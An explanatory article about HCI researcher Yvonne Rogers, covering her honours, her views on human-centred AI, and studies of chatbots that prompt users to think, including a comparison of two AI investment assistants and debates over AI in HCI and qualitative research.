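The Royal Society lists a 2020 "MRC and Suffragette Award" in mathematics and computing for Rogers. This is the Suffrage Science award, which is for women in science and has links to Britain's Medical Research Council. Holders choose their successors and pass on a piece of jewellery to them.

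The Royal Society then gave her the Milner Award, a prize for computer scientists in Europe, "for contributions to Human-Computer Interaction and the design of human-centred technology". Some biographies date the award to 2021 and others to 2022, since it was announced in August 2021 but was for 2022. In May 2022 the society also elected her a fellow, one of the highest honours for a scientist in Britain. It considers her best known for her work on learning technologies, external cognition and studies in the wild.

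SIGCHI gave her its lifetime research award in the same year, and the University of St Gallen in Switzerland awarded her an honorary doctorate in 2023.

The US National Academy of Engineering elected her as one of 20 new international members in February 2024 and inducted her that September. The academy's *Induction Ceremony* (2024) programme gives her citation as "For advancing human-centric computing through technical innovations and worldwide education." The academy does not name specific work, but "worldwide education" very probably refers to the textbook.

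## What does she say about AI, and what have her experiments found?

Rogers wants AI to help people think for themselves. She argued against calm computing out of the same concern. Since the early 2020s, she and her colleagues have built and tested chatbots and assistants that question their users or comment on their reasoning. Her experiments partly support her view, but they also show that people sometimes get more from a direct suggestion than from being made to think first.

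### Human-centred AI

Human-centred AI means designing AI to extend what people can do and keep them in control, instead of replacing them. Stanford University opened an institute for it in 2019. In *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* (2026), Rogers, Churchill and colleagues describe a "call to arms" in the early 2020s, when supporters tried to widen a largely technical field to include the needs of people and society. The supporters wanted a person to stay in charge of the system, whether it was a home thermostat, a self-driving car or an industrial process.

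In 2022, Rogers wrote a commentary called "Human-centred AI: the new zeitgeist". She wrote that the goal was to design AI that would "enhance human capacities" and give people better experiences rather than automate them out of their tasks. She also wanted to rethink how people and machines interact, while dealing with what she called "the creeping creepiness of AI".

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, quotes this definition alongside others from IBM and the European Union in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025). She thinks the term "human-centred AI" conveys very little, because all AI involves human thought. She defines AI broadly, as any relationship in which a technology appears to do some of a person's mental work, so even an abacus can qualify.

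Guest is concerned with how technology affects people's skills. It may enhance a skill, replace some mental work while leaving the skill intact, or displace the skill, which she considers harmful. The effect can depend on the user. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using a calculator, but a child who always uses one may never learn to add.

This is an objection to Rogers's wording more than to her aim. Her definition says to avoid replacement, but according to Guest, replacement can be harmless and the danger is losing a skill. Guest's test of whether a skill is lost is better, and Rogers uses a similar one when she asks what students will fail to learn if ChatGPT writes their essays.

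The two disagree more about chatbots. Guest argues that the user of a typical chatbot contributes only a prompt and so has little chance to learn anything substantial. Rogers's answer is to design chatbots that make the user contribute more. Guest also objects that chatbots hide the labour of the poorly paid people who refine them, an issue Rogers doesn't discuss in her 2025 paper on learning.

### Why students should sometimes make more effort

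In *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (2025), Rogers argues that students who let AI write their homework save time and may hand in better work, but that people learn to think partly by learning to write. She therefore asks whether AI tools could sometimes require more effort from students and make that effort feel worthwhile.

To show how common the practice is, she cites a 2024 report in which more than half of 13- to 18-year-olds said generative AI had helped them with things like ideas and reading. A year later, another report found that 92% of university students were using it. The two figures don't measure a one-year rise, because the surveys asked different groups different questions.

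Her argument starts from what psychologists call the "effort paradox". People tend to avoid effort when they have the choice, yet they also find it rewarding. Someone might pay to have dinner delivered but get more satisfaction from shopping for the ingredients and cooking it. Similarly, in the "IKEA effect", people can find furniture more rewarding if they built it from a flatpack than if it arrived assembled.

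Both ideas are about how people feel about their work, and a student can be proud of an essay without having learned much from it. Rogers leaves open whether students who are more aware of the value of effort will learn better or remember more. Her best evidence on learning comes from other researchers' experiment with 14- and 15-year-olds. Some used AI to help them understand a text, some took notes, and some did both. By her account, the pupils liked how AI made difficult material easier to follow, but writing their own notes helped them understand and remember more.

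She does not want every task to be harder. AI can help students who are staring at a blank page or whose thoughts are muddled. In a survey she cites, students with conditions such as ADHD and autism said ChatGPT helped them structure their writing and understand complex topics.

She proposes shifting effort from producing a first version to checking and improving it. A student might ask AI for an essay plan, then check its claims, criticise its argument and improve on it. Someone learning to program might let AI write the first version and spend the time saved on testing it. Teachers could ask for a record of the conversation with the AI that shows which ideas were the student's own, and which suggestions the student rejected and why.

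This works only if students make the effort later. Rogers cites a survey in which office and other knowledge workers said they spent less effort finding information and more checking what AI gave them. But the survey's title refers to "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort", so some of the effort may disappear unless a teacher or a tool requires it.

Rogers suggests several kinds of AI tool that could make students think for themselves. One would slow students down with open-ended questions and have them do some steps with AI and others without it. Another would help them clarify a half-formed idea over several exchanges, much as people use sketches in external cognition, except that the tool can reply. She also imagines AI that acts as a sparring partner by arguing against a student. She asked "Can AI help us think for ourselves?" in a 2022 Royal Society lecture, three years before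 the paper.

With ten others, Rogers wrote the paper for Tools for Thought, a workshop at CHI 2025, the main HCI conference. The workshop was about how generative AI affects human thinking and how designers might protect and augment it. She also contributed to the later synthesis of the workshop's discussions.

### VoiceViz

Rogers and her colleagues began with what they called "Proberbots", chatbots that ask questions without waiting for the user to start. One of them, VoiceViz, helped teams analyse complicated health data shown in a series of charts. When a team seemed stuck, VoiceViz offered a hint or asked something like "What might have caused the sudden spike?", leaving the team to find the answer.

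Rogers reports that the questions led to more collaboration, deeper discussion and more hypotheses. Her summary omits the number of participants and the size of the improvements. The original study appears to be *It's Good to Talk* (Reicherts, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), which, according to its subtitle, compares voice and screen-based interactions. If so, the improvements may show only that spoken questions work better than written ones, not that teams do better with a chatbot than without one.

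The group then combined a voice assistant with virtual reality in a tool called SelVReflect. Twenty people used it to look at a difficulty in their own lives from different angles, and gained a better understanding of it and of themselves. That is encouraging, but people might well feel the same after reflecting on a problem without any technology.

### Two investment assistants

The investment study is a better test of Rogers's argument because it compared an assistant that requires effort with one that saves it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang, Rogers and three colleagues built a simulated trading website with 31 exchange-traded funds, which are collections of investments that trade like a single share. Participants had to invest for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio and was investing for about ten years.

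Participants began in August 2024 with $10,000 and no AI. The researchers then moved the date to 2026 and later to 2028, using invented news and prices, and gave participants another $10,000 each time. Participants used an assistant called RecommendAI in one of these two later rounds and ExtendAI in the other, in random order.

With RecommendAI, participants pressed a button and saw which funds to add or remove. With ExtendAI, they first had to write down what they planned to do and why, and the assistant returned their text with its comments in bold. One participant planned to buy only one of two biotech-related funds, and ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk. Each assistant gave its advice only once.

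The study had 20 participants according to Rogers's effort paper, but 21 according to the original paper. The researchers first recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Four of the five people they found there could not answer questions about exchange-traded funds well enough, so the researchers turned to mailing lists and people they knew. Eighteen of the final participants had invested in such funds before.

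| Result | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident before seeing how the portfolio did | 18 people | 14 people |
| Felt satisfied afterwards | 9 people | 14 people |
| Said it gave them new insights | 14 people | 11 people |
| Found it helpful | 15 people | 17 people |
| Preferred it | 11 people | 10 people |

Writing the rationale took about eight minutes, which accounts for nearly all the extra time with ExtendAI. Some participants found it "just annoying", and some had trouble putting a vague strategy into words. Others thought the work was worth it because it stopped them from investing on impulse. RecommendAI also took effort, but later, when people had to judge whether the advice was good. One participant found this harder than using ExtendAI because they had to check every point in the recommendations.

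Both assistants helped people diversify. On average, participants added three countries to their portfolios with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, but they balanced industries slightly better with RecommendAI. These differences were small compared with the variation among participants, and the researchers did not test whether they could be due to chance. In her summary, Rogers says ExtendAI led to "better outcomes", which is too strong; the wording in the original paper's abstract is "slightly better".

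With RecommendAI, 18 people felt confident in their decisions beforehand, but only 9 were satisfied once they saw how their portfolios had performed. With ExtendAI, both figures were 14. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on RecommendAI's advice without understanding the risks, or felt that the decision was less their own and blamed the assistant when it went badly. One participant said they followed the recommendations "without thinking too much about it". However, people rated their satisfaction after only two years of invented returns, a short time for someone investing for ten, so the ratings partly reflect how the made-up market happened to move.

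Rogers had not expected people to value the direct recommendations so much. RecommendAI drew their attention to funds they had not considered, and 45% of the trades they made with it came from its suggestions. Some people using ExtendAI wanted fresher ideas, and one complained that it was too "stuck in my way of doing things".

Part of that complaint stems from the experiment's design, because the researchers told ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds so that the two assistants would differ clearly. Some participants also found its comments too positive, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind both assistants. A newer model with different instructions might be more critical and offer more new ideas.

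ExtendAI's feedback was most useful to people who were still making up their minds. Those who already had a detailed plan got less from the feedback, sometimes because the plan was good and sometimes because they had become attached to it. One participant remembered looking for sentences that confirmed their plan. This weakens the case for having people think more before they turn to AI, since the effort can also make them less willing to change their minds.

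Participants made sensible suggestions for reducing the burden. They could set up a trial trade on the screen and add a line explaining it, rather than write out a whole strategy, or they could discuss one fund at a time. An assistant could then comment on their reasons and propose an alternative while they were still open to one.

Rogers takes the study to show that effort is useful before the advice with ExtendAI and after it with RecommendAI. She applies this to students, but acknowledges that she is extrapolating. The participants were making investments, not studying how to invest, and nobody tested whether they could make better decisions later without an assistant. Guest would need to know that before saying that ExtendAI had enhanced a skill.

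### When AI can do HCI research

In 2026 Rogers asked what generative AI would mean for her profession. The Connected Experiences Lab's *Talk by Professor Yvonne Rogers* announced her February lecture at Nottingham Trent University, "Human-Computer Interaction in a Crisis". In the abstract, she wrote that AI could now competently do many jobs that researchers and designers used to do, such as simulating users, analysing interviews, designing apps and writing "an impressive CHI paper". She asked whether the field should accept or resist these changes.

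That April she moderated a panel on the same question at CHI in Barcelona. She wrote the panel paper with Elizabeth Churchill, Matt Jones, Lucia Terrenghi and Johannes Schöning. They write that HCI researchers had set out to make AI more human-centred, but that the balance is now shifting towards AI doing the work of HCI.

Simulated users are one example. The company Synthetic Users offers user research with "human-like AI participants" instead of real people. This is faster and cheaper, and could help designers consider groups who are hard to recruit. AI can also write the personas that Rogers's textbook teaches designers to create. Critics say that nobody can tell how the AI produced a persona or whom it represents, so a design team may leave out real users without noticing.

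Rogers and colleagues add that these concerns do not arise when people write the personas, but a designer can also base a persona on a stereotype or a handful of interviews. The stairs study suggests a further problem with simulated interviews, because even a perfect imitation of people's answers in that study would have missed the change that the logs recorded.

The panel paper also reports that significant numbers of participants in online studies use generative AI to answer the questions, which casts doubt on the findings. Researchers who avoid simulated users may therefore still collect AI-generated answers.

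The fiercest dispute in the paper is about reflexive thematic analysis, a way of finding and interpreting patterns in interviews and other qualitative data. In October 2025 five researchers published an open letter against using generative AI for it, and more than 400 qualitative researchers signed the letter. They argued that the method depends on a person making meaning from the data, and that AI has no consciousness or human understanding.

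Susanne Friese, who defends the use of AI in qualitative research, replied that the letter rests on a false premise, because nobody proposes that AI take over the researcher's interpretation. She compared rejecting AI for this reason to rejecting highlighters because they cannot interpret a text. She thinks researchers should work out how to use AI as a tool.

Friese's position is closer to human-centred AI as Rogers defines it. But her comparison of a chatbot to a highlighter is weak, because a chatbot can choose the passages and propose the themes, while a highlighter marks only what the researcher chooses. The letter's strongest argument is that interpretation is the researcher's own job, and this holds however capable AI becomes. The argument is weaker against using AI for the routine work around the interpretation.

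The investment study shows one way to divide work between software and researchers. Zoom transcribed the interviews automatically, and a researcher corrected the transcripts. Four researchers then developed categories for sorting what people had said, and three of them did the reflexive thematic analysis themselves.
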